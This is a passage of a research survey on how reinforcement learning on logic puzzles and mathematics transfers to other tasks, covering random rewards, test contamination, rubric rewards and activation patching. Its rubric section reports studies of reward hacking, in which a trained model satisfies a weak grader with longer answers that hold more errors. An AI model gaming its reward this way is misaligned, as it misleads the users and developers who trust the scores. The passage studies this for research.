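Other experiments cover only one row of the grid, training models on many kinds of puzzle and testing them mainly on mathematics. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces generators and checkers for tasks such as Sudoku, ciphers and bracket matching. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses seven kinds of puzzle and tests on MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from. The table compares their results with those from the two grids that include knights and knaves.

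| Experiment | Model | Kinds of puzzle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | 36.4 | 60.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 1 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 35 | 68.6 | 82.0 |
| Wong and colleagues | not named | 7 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

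Every score rose, by between 1 and 24 points. The gains tend to be largest where the starting score is low, and a low starting score may partly reflect the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Base starts at 56.4% in one experiment and 64.6% in the other. Reinforcement learning may have undone some of the harm from a prompt that didn't suit the model.

The instruct versions of the models that Liu and colleagues used scored 76.4% and 82.2% on MATH500 without training on these puzzles, so puzzle training brought the base models closer to their instruct versions but not past them. Some of the puzzles also require arithmetic, so a gain in mathematics after this sort of training isn't purely a transfer from logic. In a cryptarithm such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, for example, the solver must find the digit that each letter stands for.

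Wong and colleagues report an average gain of 8.22% across seven mathematics tests, but that is a relative figure. The average score rose by 3.66 points, from 44.51% to 48.17%, and all of the rise came from three tests. Two of these have only 30 and 40 problems, and their gains amount to two and three more correct answers, respectively. The score on the third, a set of Chinese college entrance questions, rose from 33.0% to 47.3%. Scores on the other four tests changed little, and three of them fell. Training on Zebra puzzles alone slightly lowered the overall average.

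There is better evidence that logic can take up part of a model's training without hurting its performance in other subjects. Liu and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on mathematics, code and logic. The model trained on logic as well did better on BBEH, a difficult general reasoning test (28.6% against 18.5%), and on science (57.5% against 55.2%). It also scored about one point higher on mathematics and code, even though less of its training was on those subjects.

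It is less clear whether training on a mixture of domains improves performance on logic. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding mathematics and science to logic training raised the knights-and-knaves score from 88.1% to 95.4%. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, adding mathematics and code to puzzle training lowered the average puzzle score from 62.0% to 49.7%.

### Deeper proofs and richer logics

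These experiments vary the subject, but they don't vary the logic systematically. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, did that with ScaleLogic, a problem generator with separate controls for proof depth and expressiveness. Each problem lists some facts and rules and four possible conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The generator builds it in five steps:

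1. It chooses four conclusions, such as "Alice is not a bird", and works backwards from each. It adds a rule that would establish the conclusion, then more rules that would establish that rule's conditions, until it reaches the chosen depth. The conditions left at the end become the given facts.
2. It uses a new property for each new condition, unless it is reusing a general rule, so that each conclusion has only one proof.
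3. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by removing a fact or rule or, in logics with "not", by reversing part of one.
4. It adds up to five distracting rules that don't change which conclusion follows.
5. It replaces the properties with random five-letter strings and shuffles the facts, rules and conclusions.

Each wrong conclusion has a proof that is complete except for one broken link, so a model can't easily pick out the right one from superficial features such as the number of rules, which BERT had learned to use as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with the solver Z3 and found no errors. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model has to learn on its own how to search for a proof.

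The generator has five levels of expressiveness, each including everything in the levels before it. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, for each combination of level and depth. For each level, the last column of the table shows the highest average score that any copy trained at that level reached on eight tests of mathematics and science. The model averaged 49.39% before this training.

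| Level | Example of what it adds | Exponent | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 52.00 |
| Conjunction | If Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 51.96 |
| Negation | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 53.92 |
| Disjunction | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 56.18 |
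| Quantification | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 60.05 |

The exponent describes how quickly training gets harder as proofs get deeper. Let D be the greatest depth in the training problems and T the number of training steps a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that

T ≈ a × D<sup>γ</sup>,

where a is a constant and γ is the exponent in the table. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by 2<sup>γ</sup>, which is about 2 for implication only and about 6 for quantification. With quantification, training took 98 steps at depth 8. The formula then gives 98 × (14/8)<sup>2.6</sup> ≈ 420 steps at depth 14, and the actual figure was 414. With implication only, the model needed just 80 steps to learn chains up to 96 inferences long.

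This relationship, called a power law, fitted the data better than an exponential curve at all five levels. That matters because exponential growth would soon make deeper proofs impossible to learn. But each exponent was estimated from a limited range of depths, mostly with one run at each. Wang and colleagues say the law describes the range they tested and don't claim it proves what happens at much greater depths.

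Richer logics also have longer rules, so the length of the wording, rather than the logic, could have made training harder. To test this, Wang and colleagues padded the simplest rules with phrases that don't affect the logic, such as "and True" and "or False". The exponent hardly changed (0.98 with padding and 1.06 without, over the same depths). The training schedule did affect the exponent. At the conjunction level, starting with shallow proofs and gradually adding deeper ones lowered it from 1.70 to 1.33, while training only on the deepest proofs raised it to 2.36.

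The link between expressiveness and the amount of training needed seems to hold for other models. For Qwen3-8B, the exponents rose from 0.99 to 2.53. For Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family, they were 0.87, 1.37 and 1.39 at the first three levels, the only ones tested.

### Which logic helps most with mathematics

Training with quantification up to depth 14 produced the 60.05% average. Scores rose from 21.7% to 43.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, from 83.9% to 91.5% on MATH-500, and from 42.6% to 48.2% on GPQA. Six of the eight tests are in mathematics and two are in science, so the average provides little evidence about reasoning outside technical subjects.

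One problem shows what the model may have learned. The task is to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one solution. Removing the logarithms gives a quadratic equation. The original model failed on all eight attempts. In the attempt that the paper prints, it counted only the values of k for which the quadratic has a single root, and answered 2. The trained model also counted the values for which the quadratic has two roots but only one is allowed, because logarithms need positive inputs. It gave the right answer, 501, on seven of eight attempts. Working through separate cases is also how one handles "or" in a logic problem, but a single example doesn't prove that the model learned to do so from logic problems.

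Richer logics take longer to learn, so they might help more simply because the model trains for longer. Wang and colleagues made two comparisons to check this. The first used problems of depth 12, except for implication only, where they used depth 16 because the model could already solve most of the shallower problems. The average gain rose from 0.49 points with implication only to 8.10 with quantification. The second compared models after about 100 training steps, regardless of problem depth, and the gain rose from 2.32 points to 6.33. The number of steps therefore can't explain the whole advantage. But models write longer answers when they train on richer logics, so an equal number of steps doesn't mean an equal amount of computation.

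Training on propositional logic also helps with mathematics. The first four levels are all propositional, and the fourth produced almost two-thirds of the total gain. The quantification problems involve at most two people, so each "anyone" rule could be rewritten as a propositional rule for each person. These problems may help because the model has to find the right instance of a general rule and use the rule more than once. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on a standard propositional problem, finding true and false values that satisfy a long list of "or" conditions. After 105 steps, its average score was 54.10%, close to the 55.72% it reached after 98 steps of training on quantification.

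The trained models eventually failed on deeper problems of the same kind. Models trained on problems up to depths 12 and 14 fell to about the level of guessing at roughly three times those depths, even though Wang and colleagues let them write answers four times as long as in training. Training on deeper proofs raised this limit but didn't remove it. Still, a trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 40% at depth 28. Of six much stronger models without this training, only Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, did as well. So a model can get much better at competition mathematics without learning a procedure that solves logic problems at every depth.

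### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning might raise mathematics scores by eliciting what the model already knew. Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that information.

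Clipping may explain why even random rewards push a model in a consistent direction. This safeguard in GRPO limits how much the probability of each token can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. The limit restricts rare choices more than common ones, so many random updates may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which apparently helps it with mathematics.

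Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models in the same study, and sometimes made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen is a special case because its training data contained the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

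Others doubt that memorisation is the main cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model can be good at some artificial puzzles without having seen the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Its training problems don't come from any of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so contaminated training problems are an unlikely explanation, but the model could still remember answers to the test.

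A more extreme experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens in place of mathematics problems. The prompt still included instructions to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompt contained only the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

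OLMo 2 gained up to 48 points from training that included no mathematics problems and no information about which answers were right. The 24 points that Yang and colleagues' model gained on MATH500 after logic training are therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from logic. It was a Qwen base model that started well below the score it could reach. Training a copy on the same puzzles with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from eliciting existing ability. All the grids described above have the same weakness because they use Qwen models.

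Stojanovski and colleagues found that the gains from training can depend greatly on the model. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Qwen2.5 gained 9.7 points on MATH, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama 3.2 gained only 1.1, from 45.1% to 46.2%, even though they trained it for more steps.

Elicitation is a less convincing explanation for gains on the puzzles themselves. Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model matched the trained one after 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mainly made it more reliable. On Zebra puzzles, the trained models could solve problems that the originals couldn't, even with many attempts. But the trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the original on AIME, and the results depended on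 how randomly the models chose their words, so this test can't cleanly separate new skills from old ones.

### Testing ScaleLogic against elicitation

Wang and colleagues included the random-reward comparison that the grid experiments lack. They trained Qwen3-4B in four ways on the same problems, which involved quantification and had a depth of 8. One run rewarded correct answers, one rewarded any answer in the required format, and one gave random rewards. In the fourth, the model learned to imitate proofs that a solver had checked. The table gives percentages.

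| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 |
| Reward for format | 37.43 | 49.36 |
| Random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 |
| Imitation of proofs | 97.30 | 24.08 |

Only the reward for correct answers improved the other scores, so the gain can't come just from learning the format or from the general effects of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model. Contamination alone doesn't explain it either, since random rewards should also have brought out memorised answers. Random rewards may have failed to improve scores here partly because Qwen3-4B wasn't a base model. It already scored 84% on MATH-500, so training had less left to elicit by simple means.

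Imitation gave the best results on new logic problems but the worst on everything else, a more extreme outcome than the null result from imitating propositional proofs. The average had already fallen to 25.04% after one pass through the data, so training for too long didn't cause the damage. The imitated proofs were also short. On new logic problems, the model that learned from them made about 7 statements per answer, while the model that learned from rewards made about 50. The imitation-trained model may no longer try out possibilities before it answers.

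The longer reasoning was mostly sound. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the statements in 1,768 correct answers from the reward-trained model, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the premises. In 96.5% of the answers, the model explicitly derived the conclusion it chose. So it had learned to reason, although the reward depended only on the final answer. It also improved on logic problems from other sources, such as multiple-choice Zebra puzzles, where its score rose from 64.70% to 75.10%.

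Training on logic problems may still have elicited a habit of long reasoning that the model had learned earlier and that would also help with mathematics. Qwen3-4B can write long chains of thought in its reasoning mode, which Wang and colleagues had switched off. As training with correct rewards went on, the model's answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while random rewards shortened them to 1,200. Comparing the trained model with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode would help to test this explanation.

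Results from several attempts per problem are inconclusive. After the longest training, up to depth 14, the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries rose from 40% to 67%, or 8 more of the 30 problems. On GPQA's science questions, the same measure fell from 76% to 72%, although the average score rose. The training may have enabled the model to solve some new mathematics problems, while mostly making it more consistent on science questions.

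Wang and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Qwen3-8B, and the average rose from 50.93% to 60.53%. They didn't report mathematics scores for Ministral, so their evidence that logic training helps with mathematics comes only from Qwen.

Outside that family, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* reports the most encouraging result. A version of OLMo 3 improved from 16% to 36% on very hard mathematics problems after training only on puzzles. Imitating puzzle solutions accounted for about 7 of those 20 points. The rest came with reinforcement learning, which included a bonus for correct solutions that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Without such a bonus, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of methods the model used.

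## From tasks with checkable answers to open-ended tasks

Training on logic puzzles can raise a model's mathematics score, but a program can check the answers in both subjects. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to word a complaint to a landlord, have no answer key. The main experiments on whether training on checkable tasks helps with such questions train models on mathematics, so their results apply to logic only by analogy.

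### An index of transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models with the models they were trained from, using twelve tests in three groups. The first group is mathematics, including MATH500 and the AIME competition. The second, "other reasoning", covers programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams. The third, "non-reasoning", has four tests. CoQA is a series of questions about a passage, MC-TACO tests common sense about time, IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, and HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information.

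The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the old score. Huan and colleagues average these gains within each group and calculate

Transferability Index = (average relative gain in another group / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100.

For a model that got better at mathematics, a value above 0 means that the other group improved too.

One of the models is the researchers' own, trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 1.82. Its relative gains on HaluEval, MC-TACO and IFEval were 0.14, 0.09 and 0.01. The average relative gain across these four non-reasoning benchmarks is 0.516, and the average for mathematics is 1.759, so the index is 0.516 / 1.759 × 100 = 29.3.

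CoQA accounts for 88% of that non-reasoning gain because its starting score was low, which makes any improvement look large. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The index also becomes very large when mathematics barely improves. One model got 741.5 for other reasoning after a small gain in mathematics and a jump from 10.7% to 69.3% on the planning test. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 54.3% for the same starting model on that test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, so much of the jump may come from how the test was run. The sign of the index is therefore more informative than its size.

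The table gives the index for some of the models.

| Model | Training | Started from | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | instruct model | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | instruct model | 25.9 | −28.0 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | instruct model | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| General-Reasoner 14B | SFT | base model | 147.7 | −56.6 |
| General-Reasoner 14B | reinforcement learning | base model | 262.9 | 38.9 |
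| SimpleRL Llama 3.1 8B | reinforcement learning | base model | 88.5 | 76.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | reinforcement learning | base model | 15.8 | −6.8 |

In the full list, all nine SFT models got worse on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning improved. But seven of the nine SFT models started as instruct models, which already followed instructions well and so could get worse at it. All six reinforcement learning models started as base models, which had more room to improve.

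### Imitation against reinforcement learning

To compare the methods fairly, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For the SFT version, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept only those with the right final answer, and trained the smaller model to imitate them. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
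|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and SFT did about equally well on mathematics and science, but SFT made the model much worse at other tasks. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how much each method changes the original model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so it changes mainly where a change earns more reward. In SFT, it has to reproduce another model's text word by word, including habits unrelated to correctness.

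They support this account with measurements of the models' outputs. For a request to write a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets, the base model would have ranked only 14 tokens of the reinforcement-learning model's answer differently. For the SFT model's answer, the number was 158, and many of these tokens were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong to a long mathematical deliberation. In mathematics, the models' internal activations also shifted less under reinforcement learning than under SFT. On the non-reasoning tests, the average shift was almost the same for both methods (36.9 and 38.2), but the scores moved in opposite directions, so the size of the shift can't explain the difference in scores. The SFT run also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which could account for some of its larger changes.

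A HaluEval score of 2.3% is far below chance. The questions call for a yes or a no, so a model that had merely forgotten its facts should still get about half of them right. The SFT model must usually have failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they repeated the comparison with nearly the same data. Their SFT version of Qwen scored 0.0% on HaluEval, but its scores went from 36.1% to 36.4% on the healthcare exams and from 50.0% to 66.7% on MC-TACO. The model didn't have to write anything on those two tests, because they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Much of what looks like lost ability may be a habit of answering in the wrong form.

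Reinforcement learning did worse in the second study than in the first. These are some of the results for Cheng, Huang and colleagues' two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruct model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
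| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Qwen got worse at following instructions and spotting made-up information, though it had improved slightly at both in the first study. Its relative gains on the four non-reasoning tests would still average 88%, entirely because of CoQA and MC-TACO. On several tests, the same training improved one model and worsened the other.

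One of Qwen's failures with tools shows how this can happen. The task was to call a function to request five facts about axolotls. The original model made the call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then generated a made-up continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, which counted as an error. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics makes some general strategies more likely and others less likely, and that performance drops on tasks that need a strategy that has become less likely. Continuing to work is useful in a long proof but harmful when the task is to make one request.

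A program can grade nearly all of these tests, including the "non-reasoning" ones. They show how mathematics training affects performance on other checkable tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it improves a model's advice or explanations.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers usually improve a model's conversation through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Comparing RLHF with mathematics training would normally change both the questions and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes.

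They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. For the first two sets, the reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the reference. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

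Two of the tests are open-ended. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard is similar, but its requests are harder and the comparison responses come from an older version of GPT-4.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
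| No training | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat led to nearly as high a MATH500 score as training on mathematics, and to much better performance in conversation. The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the run trained on mathematics scored 82.4% on MATH500 and 35.6% on AlpacaEval, while the run trained on chat scored 81.0% and 63.6%.

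Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, so the model can't have learned much mathematics from them. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%, which was more than half of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from eliciting ability the model already had. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, so the improvement wasn't only in presentation. The reward model may also recognise correct reasoning to some extent, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

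A different experiment includes the random-reward comparison that would help to test this. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on open-ended requests, rewarding it for including keywords from good reference answers and matching their style. This raised its score on MATH from 54.0% to 60.6%, but random rewards raised it almost as much, to 59.7%. Its score on AlpacaEval rose from 0.8% to 23.7% with the informative reward, but only to 3.7% with random ones. The information in the reward therefore mattered much more for conversation than for mathematics. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the MATH score barely changed under either reward, but the AlpacaEval score again improved much more with the informative one.

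The verifier in Yin and colleagues' experiment couldn't provide that information, because it gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a cryptic one if both reach the right number. But changing the reward isn't enough by itself. Switching to the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval with web questions but only 4.4 with mathematics prompts, presumably because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways that matter to a reader. More checkable questions don't seem to make up for the missing information either, since General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3%.

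Still, mathematics training raised AlpacaEval scores from 4.3% to 29.9%. Much of this apparent transfer to open-ended tasks probably comes from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests, mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%.

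The order of training matters too. When a model trained on chat was then trained on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, which erased part of the gain from the first stage. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both, reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Developers can therefore train for both skills together, although this mixture improved conversation less than training on chat alone did.

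### When a model marks the answers

The gap between 29.9% and 61.2% depends on the ratings of another language model, Qwen2-72B. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and Qwen2-72B probably rates answers similarly. The chat-trained model, unlike the mathematics-trained one, was therefore trained on something close to what AlpacaEval measures, like a model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles and then tested on them.

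Yin and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. The AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9% for the mathematics-trained model and 21.9% for the chat-trained model, which reduced the chat-trained model's lead from 31 points to 13. Length explains only part of that lead. The chat-trained model's typical response was about two-thirds longer, but the model still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Both judges could still favor responses that human readers would not, and the experiment included no human readers.

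A model could get a low score from such a judge even if its reasoning did transfer. The mathematics-trained model might reason about a job offer as well as the chat-trained one but explain its reasoning less helpfully. A model with a formalist bias could also lose points for an answer that is logically correct but misses what the person meant. To tell whether reasoning transferred, researchers would have to score the reasoning in open-ended answers separately from the writing.

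### Rubrics as rewards

A compromise between a verifier and an overall impression is a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. Suppose an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat has had several falls, and the family asks whether blood thinners are too dangerous. A rubric could give points for explaining the risk of stroke, for mentioning an earlier bleed, and for recommending a talk with the doctor. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and in the simplest case

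reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Scoring answers with a rubric makes an open-ended question look like a checkable one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a higher rubric score means a better answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the results.

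With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model mostly learned to satisfy the grader. All three checkers rejected 39% of the newly awarded points early in the medical training and 65% by the end. A common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share rejected by all three checkers stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even with the stronger grader, the judges' preference depended on whether they used the rubric. The three models judging medical answers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

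The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should include and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Nobody can list every way an answer could mislead, whereas the facts a good answer mentions are easy to list. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that all their judges are models.

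*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that scores from the training judge and a stronger judge diverge. But rubric training can produce answers that people prefer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the model compared pairs of stories, and the researchers introduced the criteria one at a time so that the model couldn't keep exploiting the same ones. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores instead, the reward kept rising, but the win rate, judged by a stronger model, levelled off at around 55% to 65%.

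### Law, medicine and finance

For professional subjects, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with the models they came from. All 18 had gone through reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics, code or both. On average, they gained 2.87 points on tests in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on tests in other domains. Results varied widely. One model trained on code gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere, while DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere.

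Hu, Zhu and colleagues then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 questions each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved results in code and vice versa, but neither helped with tests in law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with chat, and the cause may be the same, since mathematics scores seem to rise after almost any reinforcement learning. In the two 14-billion-parameter experiments, mathematics training with reinforcement learning also did little for healthcare exams, raising scores by only 2.6 points in one and 0.9 in the other.

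A model that reasons well can still fail such exams because it doesn't know the relevant law or drug, which mathematics problems don't teach. The exams also have fixed answers, so they leave out much of a professional's work, such as advising a client whose case could go either way.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) comes closer to that kind of work. After training with medical rewards, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 points in law and 7.4 in finance on PRBench Hard, a test of open-ended professional questions. A model trained with a simpler version of the rewards gained only 1.2 points overall. Because the training was in medicine rather than mathematics or logic, this is transfer between open-ended domains. PRBench also marks answers with rubrics, so the model could have earned points in law by mentioning more of what a grader might be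 looking for, the habit that Mahmoud and colleagues observed in medicine. A better test would be to have lawyers compare the answers without a rubric.

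## Evidence from inside the models

Test scores often can't show whether a model has learned to reason better or only to produce answers that graders reward, so some researchers study the computation that produces an answer. If a model uses the same computation for logic puzzles and for questions about contracts, a weakness in that computation should affect both, which is a reason to expect findings about the puzzles to carry over. If it uses different computations, a similar pattern of scores on the two may be a coincidence.

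### Activation patching

A language model processes tokens in layers, usually a few dozen. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and units called neurons transform the information at each token. The numbers these parts produce are called activations.

Activation patching tests which activations an answer depends on. Suppose a model must continue this problem with "True" or "False":

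P is True, Q is False, R = (P and Q). R is

The answer is "False". Researchers save the activations from this clean run, then give the model a corrupted version where Q is True and the answer is "True". During the corrupted run, they replace one activation, such as the one in layer 5 at the token for Q's truth value, with its saved counterpart. If the model switches back to "False", the saved activation carried the information that Q is false. Repeating this for every layer and token shows which tokens hold the information at each layer.

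In a related method, ablation, researchers replace a component's output, often with an average, and check whether the model gets worse. A circuit is a small set of components that is necessary for a task, meaning the model fails without it, and sufficient, meaning the model still succeeds when researchers ablate everything else.

### Propositional reasoning in four models

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied these methods to 20,000 pairs of problems like the one above. The problems cover eleven laws of propositional logic, such as double negation, and take one or two steps. In a two-step problem, the model must work out the value of one letter before it can evaluate the final expression. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had to answer without a chain of thought.

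The paper reports four phenomena, the first of which is staged computation. Ablating the facts did the most damage in the early layers, ablating the expression in the middle layers, and ablating the question in the late layers. This order held in all four models, on both one-step and two-step problems, and even when the expression came before the facts.

Information also collected at the tokens that end each part of the problem, such as the truth value at the end of a fact or the last token of the expression. Patching other tokens usually had little effect. When the expression comes before the facts, its last token can't carry information about them because the model hasn't processed them yet. That information must take a different route, but the order of the stages stays the same.

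"Fact retrospection" means the model keeps using the stated facts after the early layers. In the middle layers, it copies each truth value to the places where that letter appears again. In the late layers, the facts still influence the answer directly, and this influence tends to be stronger for harder rules (an average correlation of 0.45). Chen and colleagues report that the copying is clear in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, although they call it universal.

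Finally, they sorted the important attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts, transmission heads gather information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, and ablating 64 splitting heads reduced it by 0.39. Ablating 64 heads with no assigned role hardly changed it. The roles were less distinct in other models. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever role they ablated, and Mistral got much worse even when they ablated heads with no role. Finding all three roles in every model proves little by itself, because the sorting method gives every selected head one of the three labels.

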